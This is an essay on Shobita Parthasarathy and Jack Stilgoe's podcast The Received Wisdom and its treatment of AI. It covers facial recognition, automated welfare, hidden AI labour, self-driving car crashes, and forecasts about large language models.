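# The Received Wisdom: Shobita Parthasarathy and Jack Stilgoe's podcast on artificial intelligence

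## The podcast, its hosts and their approach to technology

*The Received Wisdom* is a podcast about how science and technology shape society, and who gets a say in their direction. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor at the University of Michigan, and Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London, released 39 numbered episodes between September 2019 and April 2024. They discussed vaccines, patents, gene editing, climate policy and abortion law, but artificial intelligence (AI), or something close to it, came up in about two thirds of the episodes. These discussions were at first mostly about facial recognition and automated welfare decisions, then about self-driving cars, and from 2023 about ChatGPT and its rivals.

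Both hosts work in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Parthasarathy teaches at Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy and has written books comparing how countries handle genetic testing and patents on living things. She has said, in a remark reproduced on the Ford School's *Podcasts* page, that her job has always been "to make patents sexy", because people see patenting as a technical matter and overlook the political choices involved. In July 2021 she testified on equity in energy innovation before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Stilgoe worked in policy for some years, at the think tank Demos and at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, before returning to university research. He studied geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, and later self-driving cars.

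### What the hosts mean by challenging the received wisdom

On the show's home page, *The Received Wisdom podcast*, Parthasarathy and Stilgoe say they started the podcast to share what they know with policymakers, technologists and communities, without the academic jargon. They present challenging received wisdom as a way to realize the potential of science and technology, so the show isn't simply hostile to new technology.

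Episode 2, *Technology, Optimism, and Race Featuring Ruha Benjamin*, from October 2019, illustrates the hosts' approach. They begin with the news that the Gates Foundation and the US National Institutes of Health had committed $200 million to genetic cures for sickle cell disease and HIV, aimed at sub-Saharan Africa. The news frustrated Parthasarathy. Gene therapy requires long hospital stays and equipment that the region's clinics often lack, and existing treatments for both diseases had not reached most patients there. She suspected that Africans would serve as research subjects for therapies that richer countries would end up using. Such problems, she said, are "rarely ones of the existence of a new technology" and more often ones of access to it, which depends on patents, prices and hospitals.

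Stilgoe argued the optimist's side, though he said he was uncomfortable doing so. He said that the funders were not giant companies, that the technology might do for these diseases what vaccination did for smallpox, and that the diseases of poor countries get so little attention that he hesitated to complain when they got some. He ended up in favor of pursuing the research without promising a quick solution. Both hosts' views have held up fairly well. In late 2023, regulators approved the first sickle cell treatment based on CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. The treatment worked, but its American list price was $2.2 million a patient.

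In the same conversation, Stilgoe discussed Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, who wanted to remake government research funding on the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Some scientists were delighted that an enthusiast for science had such influence. Stilgoe told them to be careful what they wished for, since being a friend of science is mostly "a relatively boring thing" that involves stable funding and patient administration. Parthasarathy doubted that a taste for disruption showed any understanding of science. Stilgoe also guessed that Cummings's vision would probably never be realized. He was partly wrong, because Britain did set up a DARPA-like agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, though it did not carry out the wider overhaul of the state that Cummings wanted.

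In both cases the hosts questioned the story told about the laboratory work, not the work itself. They asked who had framed the problem so that a technology looked like the answer, who would bear the risks, and what had happened the last time someone made a similar promise.

### The ideas behind the show

Those questions come out of STS. A good example of the field's work is Brian Wynne's 1992 paper *Misunderstood Misunderstanding*, which the hosts put on the reading list for episode 4. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists told sheep farmers that a ban on selling their animals would last about three weeks, but it lasted years. The scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, whereas in the acid, peaty soils of the hills it stays available to grass and so to sheep. The farmers knew a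 good deal about their land and flocks that the scientists did not ask about. The problem was partly the experts' failure to understand the place, though officials saw it as the public's failure to understand science.

Technology assessment applies this kind of inquiry to a technology's likely social effects, early enough to inform policy. The US Congress had an office for it from 1972 until 1995, when a new majority cut its funding. Universities have since taken up some of the work. In 2022, Parthasarathy's group at Michigan published an assessment of large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT.

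Acting early enough is difficult for a reason the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980. While a technology is young, society can easily change it, but nobody yet knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested, users have formed habits and change is difficult. Anticipatory governance is one response to this problem. It means preparing to govern a technology while its design and uses can still be changed. David Guston of Arizona State University, who did much to develop the idea, calls for institutions that consider several plausible futures without having to predict the correct one, involve the public, and have social scientists work alongside engineers while the engineers are still making choices.

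Responsible innovation is the version closest to Stilgoe, who helped found it. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, which he published with Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten in 2013, defines the aim as taking care of the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". Older research ethics is mostly concerned with whether a product is safe and whether somebody broke a rule. The paper adds questions about purpose: why do this at all, who benefits, and what else might we do? It names four dimensions, which are easiest to see in a small example. Suppose a school is about to buy an AI tutor that explains lessons and corrects exercises.

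- **Anticipation** means asking "what if?" before the decision. What if pupils let the tutor do the thinking, or the company triples its price once teachers have rebuilt their lessons around it? What if it works so well that the school stops hiring maths teachers?
- **Reflexivity** means that the people in charge examine their own assumptions. The head may believe that the pupils' trouble is a lack of individual practice. If the real trouble is that half of them miss breakfast, or that teachers keep leaving, then the tutor answers a question that nobody had.
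- **Inclusion** brings pupils, parents and teachers into the decision while "no" is still a possible answer. A consultation on which colour the login screen should have would not count.
- **Responsiveness** is the capacity to change course. A one-year trial with a few classes, a test agreed in advance and a contract that the school can leave would provide it; a five-year licence for every pupil would not.

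The authors insist that the four belong together, and the example suggests why. A school that consults everyone and then signs a contract it can't leave is unable to act on the opinions it collected. Their test case was SPICE, a British geoengineering project whose team planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon a kilometre up, as a rehearsal for spraying reflective particles much higher. The funders delayed the trial until a panel had judged how well the team had thought about its effects and consulted the public. The team cancelled the trial in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application.

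Michiel van Oudheusden argued in 2014 that the framework doesn't deal enough with power, since inviting a parent to deliberate does not make them the equal of a supplier. The opposite objection is that delay also harms people. If the tutor would have taught a struggling child to read, a year of workshops harms that child, and the four dimensions give the school no way to weigh that harm. Stilgoe was drawn to this objection in the conversation about gene therapy. The framework is best treated as a list of things to do before making a decision, and it doesn't make the decision itself any easier.

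### Format, run and the episodes on AI

In a typical episode, the hosts discuss recent news, and then one or both of them interview a guest. Episodes usually come with a reading list, and many also have study questions, since the hosts also intended the show for classrooms. Share My Lesson's *Podcasts on Science, Technology, Society and Policy Current Events with Study Questions*, a listing for teachers, recommends it for students from high school to graduate school and reports over 19,000 downloads at the time of writing. Most episodes last about an hour. A few depart from the usual format, including episode 6, which has five short interviews about COVID-19 in different countries, and episodes 26 and 27, which are a documentary by Stilgoe on self-driving cars.

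The hosts released a teaser on 12 August 2019, episode 1 in late September 2019 and episode 39 on 22 April 2024, or about one episode every six weeks. Episode 39 was still the latest on the home page in December 2025 and in podcast directories in June 2026. One directory, Metacast's *The Received Wisdom*, dates the later episodes to April 2025, but these are old episodes that someone probably uploaded again.

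The table lists the episodes related to AI, with dates from the podcast feed. The other details come from the notes that the hosts published with each episode, as collected in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of The Received Wisdom*. "News only" means that, according to the notes, the hosts discuss AI in the opening conversation and the interview is about something else.

| No. | Date | AI subject | Guest | News only |
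|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 Oct 2019 | Racial bias in automated systems | Ruha Benjamin | |
| 8 | 1 Jul 2020 | Facial recognition; automated welfare decisions | Virginia Eubanks | |
| 13 | 18 Jan 2021 | Data justice, with readings on automated hiring | Lina Dencik | |
| 17 | 13 Jun 2021 | Material costs of AI | Kate Crawford | |
| 19 | 24 Aug 2021 | Faith in technological fixes | Meredith Broussard | |
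| 21 | 16 Nov 2021 | Proposed AI Bill of Rights | Karen Levy | ✓ |
| 23 | 15 Feb 2022 | Surveillance, with a reading on crime prediction | Chris Gilliard | |
| 25 | 14 May 2022 | Large language models | Morgan Ames | ✓ |
| 26 | 10 Jun 2022 | Self-driving cars in Phoenix | Several (documentary) | |
| 27 | 15 Jul 2022 | Self-driving cars in London | Documentary | |
| 28 | 14 Sep 2022 | Hidden human labour behind AI | Mary Gray | |
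| 30 | 9 Dec 2022 | Effective altruism (AI not named) | Aziza Ahmed | ✓ |
| 31 | 15 Feb 2023 | ChatGPT | Kelly Bronson | ✓ |
| 32 | 20 Mar 2023 | AI and human values | Amy Moran-Thomas | ✓ |
| 33 | 26 Apr 2023 | Call for a moratorium | Elizabeth Ellcessor | ✓ |
| 34 | 31 May 2023 | Regulating generative AI | Cassidy Sugimoto | ✓ |
| 35 | 13 Sep 2023 | ChatGPT and other generative AI | Richard Jones | ✓ |
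| 36 | 18 Oct 2023 | Facial recognition in schools | Ashley Shew | ✓ |
| 37 | 9 Dec 2023 | US executive order; UK summit; Sam Altman | Sarah de Rijcke | ✓ |
| 38 | 2 Feb 2024 | Post Office scandal and AI regulation | Alondra Nelson | |
| 39 | 22 Apr 2024 | Existential risk | Brian Merchant | ✓ |

Some rows in the table are judgement calls. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, is included because many of its members give money or time to reducing risks from AI. Levy's interview, on the electronic monitoring of truck drivers, and Bronson's, on data-driven farming, cover subjects closely related to AI. Nelson had helped write the White House's AI Bill of Rights, which is on the reading list for episode 38, so her interview very likely touched on AI. Episodes 1, 16, 20 and 29 had shorter items on killer robots, a Tesla crash, national AI strategies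 and the safety of self-driving cars.

Until Gray's interview in September 2022, the hosts mostly covered AI by interviewing guests who had written books about some part of it. After ChatGPT's release that November, they mostly discussed AI between themselves, in a part of the show for which the notes list little more than topics. Their views are therefore least well documented from the time when AI became the biggest story in their field.

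### Who was interviewed, and what remains

The notes name 40 interviewees, of whom about four in five held university posts. Most were sociologists, anthropologists, philosophers, lawyers and scholars of STS, media or public policy. Guests from outside universities included journalists (Nicholas Carr, Angela Saini, Brian Merchant), a campaigner for cheaper medicines, a foundation officer and the co-founder of a technology magazine. Stilgoe's documentary added crash investigators, historians and company representatives. Two guests worked for a large AI developer. Gray was at Microsoft Research, and so was Crawford, according to *Kate Crawford On the Toll AI is Taking on Humans* (2021), a page from the podcast Big Tech. Both study AI's effects on people. Jones is a physicist but discussed regional inequality.

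None of the podcast's named interviewees was known mainly for technical research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend. That is unsurprising for a show about the social side of technology, and it made room for people whom AI companies seldom consult. But when the hosts discussed the call for a moratorium in episode 33, their guest was an expert on emergency alerts, and when they discussed existential risk in episode 39, their guest was a historian of the Luddites. Neither episode included anyone whose own research had led them to fear such a risk and who could respond to what was said.

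In most of the episode notes, the hosts promise a full transcript on the show's original website. The episode pages are now on Parthasarathy's own site, with summaries, reading lists and often study questions. The full transcript of episode 2 is still available as a public document that names the speakers, so the remarks in the exchange about gene therapy can be attributed to each host. Searches for the transcripts of episodes 1, 17, 25 and 31 found nothing. Some of the audio has also disappeared from Apple Podcasts, which listed 40 entries for *The Received Wisdom* in November 2024 and 17 in March 2026.

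The study questions show what the hosts wanted people to discuss, but they don't reveal either host's opinion, since a teacher may set a question either to provoke a class or to lead it. Some questions suggest a view: for the Crawford interview, The Received Wisdom's *The Next Big Science Policy and the Material Realities of AI* (2021) has students explain why so many analysts treat AI as a mathematical and abstract object. Others are open, such as the question for episode 19 on whether governments should ban facial recognition, "Why or why not?"

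## Facial recognition, hidden labour and self-driving cars, 2019 to 2022

Facial recognition came up repeatedly on the podcast before ChatGPT was released. The first guest to discuss it was Ruha Benjamin, who teaches African American studies at Princeton. The software's best-known fault was that it made more mistakes with dark faces than with pale ones, so companies set about training it on more dark faces. Benjamin told Parthasarathy in *Technology, Optimism, and Race* that this looks like progress but can do more harm. If the police use the software to watch Black neighbourhoods, a version that recognises Black people reliably will make that surveillance more effective.

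Of the other episodes on these subjects, only Stilgoe's documentary on London seems to have a surviving transcript. The other guests' books are the best guide to their views, and the hosts' replies are mostly unknown.

### Racial bias and automated welfare

Benjamin calls the wider pattern the New Jim Code, after the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South. Under Jim Crow, people could point to the law or the judge responsible. Software that learns from decades of unequal policing or hiring repeats the inequality, but its decisions look neutral and nobody seems to have made them. Her best example is a pair of phone apps that both aim to get people out of jail. Promise, a start-up that the rapper Jay-Z helped to fund, lets the authorities keep track of people on parole or awaiting trial. Appolition collects its users' spare change and passes it to local groups that pay bail for people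 who can't afford it. Benjamin objects to Promise because it gives the prison system more money and reach. Someone in jail might still prefer being tracked to staying there, but she replies that Appolition gets the same person out without tracking.

Parthasarathy cited that month's news that contractors for Google had paid homeless Black men in Atlanta $5 each for scans of their faces, often telling them it was a selfie game. The scans were meant to reduce bias in face unlock on Google's next phone, but collecting them did harm. She said people reach for technical fixes because they look simple and it is obvious which experts to ask. When she asked how to persuade someone drawn to such fixes, Benjamin suggested looking at earlier ones and at how the larger problem came back.

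Neither of them fully refuted the case for more accurate facial recognition. In January 2020 the Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an office worker, after software matched his driving-licence photo to a blurry picture of a shoplifter. Walker (2024) recounts that Williams thought their phone call was a prank until he found officers waiting at his driveway. He spent about 30 hours in custody. A better program might have spared him, and better ones exist. In WHYY's *Biased Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ed Felten describes a large study by the US standards institute NIST, which found that some algorithms had a much smaller racial gap than others.

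Accuracy matters, but it affects only how often the police misidentify someone, and Benjamin was mostly worried about what they do to people they identify correctly. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a facial recognition match alone.

In episode 8, *Facial Recognition, Algorithmic Inequality, and a racial reckoning* (2020), the hosts discussed the big companies' retreat from facial recognition. They recommended an article on Williams's arrest with the episode. According to Science Friday's *A Pragmatic Wishlist For AI Ethics* (2020), IBM said it would stop all facial recognition research, while Amazon and Microsoft paused any plans to supply the technology to American police. These decisions would not have helped Williams, because the software in his case came through a much smaller firm, DataWorks Plus.

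IBM also figures in *Automating Inequality* (2018), by that episode's guest, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. In 2006 Indiana hired a group of companies led by IBM to automate its welfare applications. Call centres and scanned documents replaced local caseworkers, and the system treated a missing page or a missed appointment as "failure to cooperate". Omega Young missed an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer. She had called to say so, but still lost her medical cover and food stamps. She died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day. Indiana cancelled the contract that year.

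One can object that this was bad administration, which can happen without a computer, and that caseworkers have prejudices too. There is also some evidence that risk scores help. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial at an American child protection agency, and fewer children went to hospital with injuries when staff could see a score. Eubanks's criticism of a similar score in Pittsburgh still holds, at least in part, because that score drew on records of public services, which would include a family's visits to a public clinic but not to a private therapist. A trial can show that a score helps children who have been reported without showing that the county monitors families fairly.

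### Cameras in schools

Parthasarathy's views on facial recognition are clearer from a report she helped write than from her comments on the show. *Cameras in the Classroom*, by Galligan, Rosenfeld and colleagues, strongly recommended banning the technology in schools. Her Technology Assessment Project at Michigan published the report in 2020. Few schools had facial recognition yet, so the team had little direct evidence and reasoned by analogy. They wrote case histories of older technologies that resembled it in form or use, and examined how those had affected the people subjected to them.

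British secondary schools, for example, installed closed-circuit television for security and then mostly used it to monitor behaviour. Pupils said that how they dressed seemed to affect how likely they were to get into trouble, and some avoided the places with cameras. India's Aadhaar identity system shut out people with damaged fingerprints or eyes, among them manual labourers and leprosy patients, who could then lose their food rations. From such cases the team predicted five effects in schools:

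- more racial discrimination;
- pupils who grow up thinking constant surveillance is normal;
- a narrower idea of the acceptable student;
- a market in pupils' data;
- errors that become part of the school's routine.

The weakness of this method is that the team chooses the analogies. A team that started with face-unlocking phones would have written a more optimistic report. But the British cameras are a close match, with the same setting, similar equipment and the same promise of security. I would give that case more weight than the Indian one, where the stakes and the bureaucracy were so different.

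The team made two claims about accuracy that are in tension. In a one-page summary from the University of Michigan (2021), they called high accuracy impossible with this technology. That is hard to defend, because in NIST's later tests the best algorithms missed well under 1 per cent of matches among good-quality mugshots, though a camera in a school corridor takes worse pictures. Galligan and colleagues made the better argument in the full report. Like Benjamin, they argued that perfect accuracy might make the cameras more damaging, because most of the effects they feared don't depend on mistakes.

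New York State came to the same conclusion about facial recognition three years later. The town of Lockport had spent about $1.4 million of state money on a system for its schools, and in December 2020 the state suspended all biometric technology in schools. On 27 September 2023 the education commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned facial recognition but let schools decide locally whether to use fingerprint readers and similar devices. The order (New York State Education Department, 2023) requires schools to consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views first. Newsday (2023) correctly reported a ban on facial recognition, while the equipment makers' trade body, the Security Industry Association, correctly announced in *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023) that the ban on other biometric devices had ended.

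The hosts discussed the decision in episode 36. It is unclear whether the Michigan report influenced the decision. A Long Island school boards' group told Newsday that it agreed with Rosa but thought security decisions should be local, since schools differ. But each district would then have to judge the supplier's claims by itself, and Rosa noted in her order how little information there was on whether the technology prevents violence.

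### Minerals, electricity and hidden work

Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), the subject of episode 17, is about what it takes to build and run AI systems. In one chapter she visits Silver Peak, a lithium mine in Nevada where brine dries in huge ponds. In *To Solve the AI Problem, Rely on Policy, Not Technology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she called AI an extractive industry that takes minerals, energy and water from the earth, labour from largely unseen workers and data from everyone. She thinks people overlook this because they picture AI as mathematics in a cloud. She and the historian Alexander Campolo use the term "enchanted determinism" for a related habit of seeing a system as both magical and uncannily accurate, and concluding that nobody can understand or regulate it.

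Electricity is a fairer test than Silver Peak, since most lithium goes into car batteries and the mine would exist without AI. In a 2024 column in *Nature*, Crawford wrote that large AI systems would probably need as much energy as entire nations within years. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of global electricity, and projected 945 for 2030. Its figure for 2025 was about 485, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). By November 2026 the projection for 2030 had reached 1,000, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

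Three quarters of that increase is nearly 390 terawatt-hours, more than Britain uses in a year, so Crawford's comparison looks sound. Still, 1,000 terawatt-hours would be only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity, and the strain will fall mostly on the places where companies build.

*Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) is entirely about the kind of labour Crawford describes. Mary Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft Research and the guest on episode 28, wrote it with the computer scientist Siddharth Suri. They ask the reader to imagine an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard. Uber's software can't match his selfie with the photo on file, so it sends both pictures to a woman working from home in Hyderabad. She has moments to decide whether they show the same man. If she says no, he can't work that day. Neither of them ever learns about the other. Gray and Suri cite an estimate that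 8 per cent of Americans have done such work at least once.

Some people like the work, and Team Human, another podcast that interviewed Gray, presented it as a possible opportunity for those who choose it. Gray and Suri would mostly agree. They want to keep the flexible hours and add the protections that employees have. The work may not last, however. Gray told the Society for Economic Anthropology that technology will not inevitably make human labour obsolete, and she and Suri argue in their book that each advance in automation creates new odd jobs at the limits of what machines can do. Language models now do much of the proofreading and captioning that the book describes. AI companies have created new work, as Gray and Suri predicted, but they are paying doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade training material, which is of little help to proofreaders.

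### Technochauvinism and the monitored truck driver

Stilgoe interviewed Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, for episode 19, *Climate Change, Vaccines, AI, and the Lure of Technochauvinism* (2021). Technochauvinism is her word for the belief that technology is always the best solution. According to New Books Network's *Artificial Unintelligence*, she argues in her 2018 book that people are so keen to do everything digitally that they have stopped demanding that the technology work.

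Broussard describes writing a program to find out whether Philadelphia's schools had the books pupils needed to prepare for the state's tests. According to the district's own records, the average school had 27 per cent of the books in the recommended curriculum, and at least ten schools had none. The district already had a computer system for tracking books, but it lacked the staff to keep the records accurate and the money to buy the missing books, and better software would not have provided either.

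Technochauvinism is a good name for a mistake, but the idea has an obvious problem with vaccines, which the hosts discussed in the same episode. A vaccine is a technological fix, and the COVID-19 vaccines saved millions of lives far faster than any reform of housing or health care could have. Broussard, who writes software herself, would say that one should use the right tool for the task. That is sensible, but it doesn't help much in deciding beforehand which tool is right.

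Karen Levy, the sociologist and lawyer interviewed in episode 21, spent ten years on research with truck drivers, according to The Good Robot's *Worker Surveillance and the US Trucking Industry with Karen Levy*. American law limits drivers' hours because tired drivers kill people. Drivers used to record their hours on paper and often lied, so since December 2017 most trucks have had to carry an electronic logging device. The devices did what their makers intended, but companies then used the same equipment to manage drivers more closely. In one exchange that Levy reports, a firm repeatedly messaged a resting driver, asking for an arrival time and demanding a call. The driver eventually answered that it was impossible to talk and sleep at the same time.

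Still, the devices' constant prompts might be justified if they kept exhausted people from driving. A 2021 study by Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that drivers kept to the legal hours more often, but crashes didn't fall. Among small firms, speeding and other unsafe driving increased, perhaps because drivers were rushing to finish within their permitted hours. Levy argues that drivers are tired because most are paid by the mile and get little or nothing for time spent waiting at warehouses. The devices record drivers' hours precisely but don't relieve this pressure to keep driving.

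### The crash in Tempe

In another chapter of the book, Broussard doubted that cars would soon drive themselves. Stilgoe, who led a research project on driverless vehicles from 2019 to 2022, visited places where companies were trying to make that happen. The first half of Stilgoe's *How could self-driving cars change the world?* (2022) is set around Phoenix, Arizona, where a self-driving test car first killed a pedestrian.

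On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix, away from any crossing. An Uber test car was approaching at about 70 kilometres an hour. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board later reconstructed the last seconds:

- **5.6 seconds before impact**, the car's radar detected Herzberg. The software took her for a vehicle.
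- **Over the next four seconds**, it changed its mind several times between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to work out that she was crossing. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians away from crossings.
- **At 1.2 seconds**, it recognised that a collision was coming. It then waited for a second, because Uber's engineers had built in a delay to prevent needless emergency stops.
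- **At 0.2 seconds**, it began to slow the car and sounded an alarm.
- **At 0.02 seconds**, Vasquez took the wheel. She braked after the car had hit Herzberg.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on a phone and had spent about a third of the journey looking away from the road. Uber had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, and some months earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

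Madeleine Elish, whose article is on the episode's reading list, calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company, despite having had very little control over what happened.

Vasquez is a difficult example, because watching television at the wheel was against the rules and plainly dangerous. But Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly. Researchers have long studied automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine that usually works, and a speaker in HRI Podcast (2019) explained that it had led some engineers to think nobody can take over safely at short notice. The Safety Board blamed Vasquez's inattention first, and then Uber's poor supervision and Arizona's weak oversight. Elish's idea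 explains why only Vasquez, of the three, ended up in court, and it doesn't require that Vasquez was innocent.

Stilgoe calls Phoenix a laboratory. A drug trial has volunteers, an outside committee that can stop it and, ideally, a duty to publish the results. Herzberg had not volunteered, and Arizona had required almost no outside oversight or publication of results. Nobody can collect consent forms from every pedestrian, and human drivers kill around 40,000 people a year in the United States, so delaying self-driving cars also harms people. The practical demands of responsible innovation are more modest: residents should have a say before testing starts, companies should share what they learn from crashes, and a regulator should be able to halt the test. The last two mattered in San Francisco in 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road. Cruise did not fully disclose what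 had happened to regulators, and California suspended its permits.

### London and the view from 2026

For the second half, Stilgoe stood at a zebra crossing in London, where drivers must give way once somebody steps out and people otherwise rely on eye contact. He asked Alex Kendall, who runs the British company Wayve, what a self-driving car would do there. Kendall said nobody could write down all the rules, so Wayve's cars learn from data how people behave. He said he had never seen a driving problem that looked unsolvable given enough data and computing power. Stilgoe thought this might unnerve pedestrians used to making eye contact with drivers.

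The historian Peter Norton was more worried about the business than the software. A driverless taxi that stops every few seconds for pedestrians makes no money. Norton said American car companies faced the same problem a century ago and got the law changed so that pedestrians had to keep out of the way. Stilgoe concluded that people should ask where self-driving cars will arrive, and in what form, instead of when.

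Kendall's optimism has held up better than Broussard's doubts. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reported in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Over 127 million driverless miles, it counted about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers. These are the company's figures, but outsiders have checked some of the crashes. In Smart Driving Cars' *Waymo crashes examined by Understanding AI's Kai Williams* (2025), Williams discussed 45 serious ones, many of which were not Waymo's fault. The distance is too short for a firm comparison of deaths, because American drivers have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

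The zebra-crossing problem also persists. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo still has staff who advise its cars remotely, and it told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of them work in the Philippines. Both Waymo and Wayve announced in 2025 that they planned driverless services in London, which will be a proper test of Norton's prediction about pedestrians.

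## Large language models and hype, 2022 to 2023

Parthasarathy and Stilgoe discussed large language models in episode 25, in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. Most people had not heard of the models, and few outside the field had used one. Parthasarathy and six colleagues at Michigan had just spent a year trying to work out how the models would affect society. The hosts put the team's report, *What's in the Chatterbox?* (Okerlund, Klasky et al., 2022), on the reading list.

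### Forecasting from highways and pipelines

The team reasoned from older technologies, as Parthasarathy's group had done with cameras in schools. They looked for technologies that did a similar job to language models, and for ones that had already caused harms people feared from language models, such as racial bias or heavy energy use. After each round they compared findings and added more cases, until they thought there were no new effects left to find.

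Okerlund and colleagues compared data centres to American highways. In the middle of the twentieth century, planners ran federally funded highways through Black and immigrant neighbourhoods, which they called blighted. In the early 1960s about 32,400 families a year lost their homes, while suburban commuters benefited. Companies would also want cheap land for the data centres that language models need, so the team concluded that poorer people would again have to move or live with pollution and strained water supplies. They also expected protest to be difficult. More than a dozen states had passed laws against pipeline protests in the name of protecting "critical infrastructure", and the team thought data centres would get the same status.

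The forecast about pollution came true in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to power a data centre near the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines there in 2025. Mass displacement has not followed, and the analogy with highways was weak on this point. A highway has to cross a city in a continuous line, and planners often wanted the neighbourhoods gone. A data centre can be built in a field, and the world's largest cluster is in Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the richest counties in the United States.

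Residents have also had more power than the team expected. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Britain did declare data centres critical infrastructure in September 2024, but mainly to protect them from cyberattacks and power cuts.

The team also forecast that language models would:

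- increase companies' appetite for personal data and make people warier of sharing it;
- spread quickly through trusted institutions, while developers blamed users for the errors;
- reinforce inequality and the dominance of English;
- change most jobs more than they eliminated them, leaving people with the harder tasks;
- fragment society, as people got information that suited them and stopped trusting that authors had written their own work.

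The report has recommendations for policymakers, a code of conduct for developers and advice for scientists. One of its more original suggestions is that AI developers learn about consent from genetics. A genetic test reveals something about a person's relatives, so some geneticists have sought permission from communities as well as individuals. People who write online similarly reveal things about family and friends. Okerlund and colleagues wanted governments and charities to help marginalised communities negotiate over their data, and public funders to support researchers who build alternatives to the companies' models. They admired Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that refused to hand over its language recordings and built its own speech recognition.

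### One Laptop per Child

The guest on episode 25 was Morgan Ames of the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote *The Charisma Machine* (2019) about One Laptop per Child. Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, started the project in 2005. He promised a rugged $100 laptop that poor children would use to teach themselves and their parents. He told *MIT Technology Review* that it was "probably the only hope" for ending poverty and creating peace. At a United Nations summit that year, the prototype's hand crank came off when Kofi Annan, the secretary-general, turned it.

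Ames calls the laptop charismatic because it persuaded people by what it seemed to promise, regardless of what it did. Many of its designers remembered teaching themselves to program as boys and assumed that other children would do the same. In Paraguay, Ames found that most children hardly used the laptops, and that the rest mostly wanted games, music and videos.

Peru spent more than $200 million on some 850,000 laptops. Santiago Cueto and colleagues (2024) followed 531 rural primary schools there for ten years, after a random draw had decided which schools got laptops first. They found no improvement in academic performance, and some evidence that children moved through the grades more slowly.

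Hype worked here partly because governments had to order the laptops before anyone could know whether children would learn from them. Anyone who objected could seem to be against educating the poor. When the machines broke or sat unused, as Okerlund and colleagues describe, the developers usually didn't admit failure, and when they did, they blamed a lack of support. In study questions reproduced by My Podcast Data, the hosts also ask students what is good about hype. One answer is that the project probably encouraged computer makers to sell small, cheap laptops to everyone else.

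The enthusiasts turned out to be closer to the truth than the sceptics about what language models could do. The hype was a good reason to ask for evidence, but it didn't indicate what the evidence would show. In 2022 the Michigan team passed on a warning from the researchers Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru that the models understand nothing and often produce nonsense. The team also noted, as a sign of progress, that GPT-3 could write snippets of code. Four years later, Anthropic's model Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising, as Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026).

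Mathematics changed even more. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. A reader who dismissed the models as hype in 2022 would have been badly wrong about what they could do, though people can still argue about whether they understand anything.

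### Kenyan workers and farm data

By episode 31, in February 2023, millions of people were using ChatGPT. In the episode's notes, *Science and Society at the White House* (2023), the hosts promised to get beyond the hype and listed Billy Perrigo's report for *Time* on the Kenyan workers who had helped make the chatbot less offensive.

To train a filter that could recognise vile text, OpenAI needed people to read and label examples. It hired Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Nairobi. Workers there took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, close to the city's minimum wage of $1.52 for a receptionist. They read descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide, and one man had recurring visions of what he had read. Some workers told Perrigo that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama said the number was 70.

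Okerlund and colleagues had forecast this division of labour from the history of social media, where well-paid staff in San Francisco wrote the rules and poorly paid moderators in the Philippines or India looked at the worst posts. Sama's workers had already done this kind of work, starting in November 2021 and stopping in February 2022, two months before the team published its forecast.

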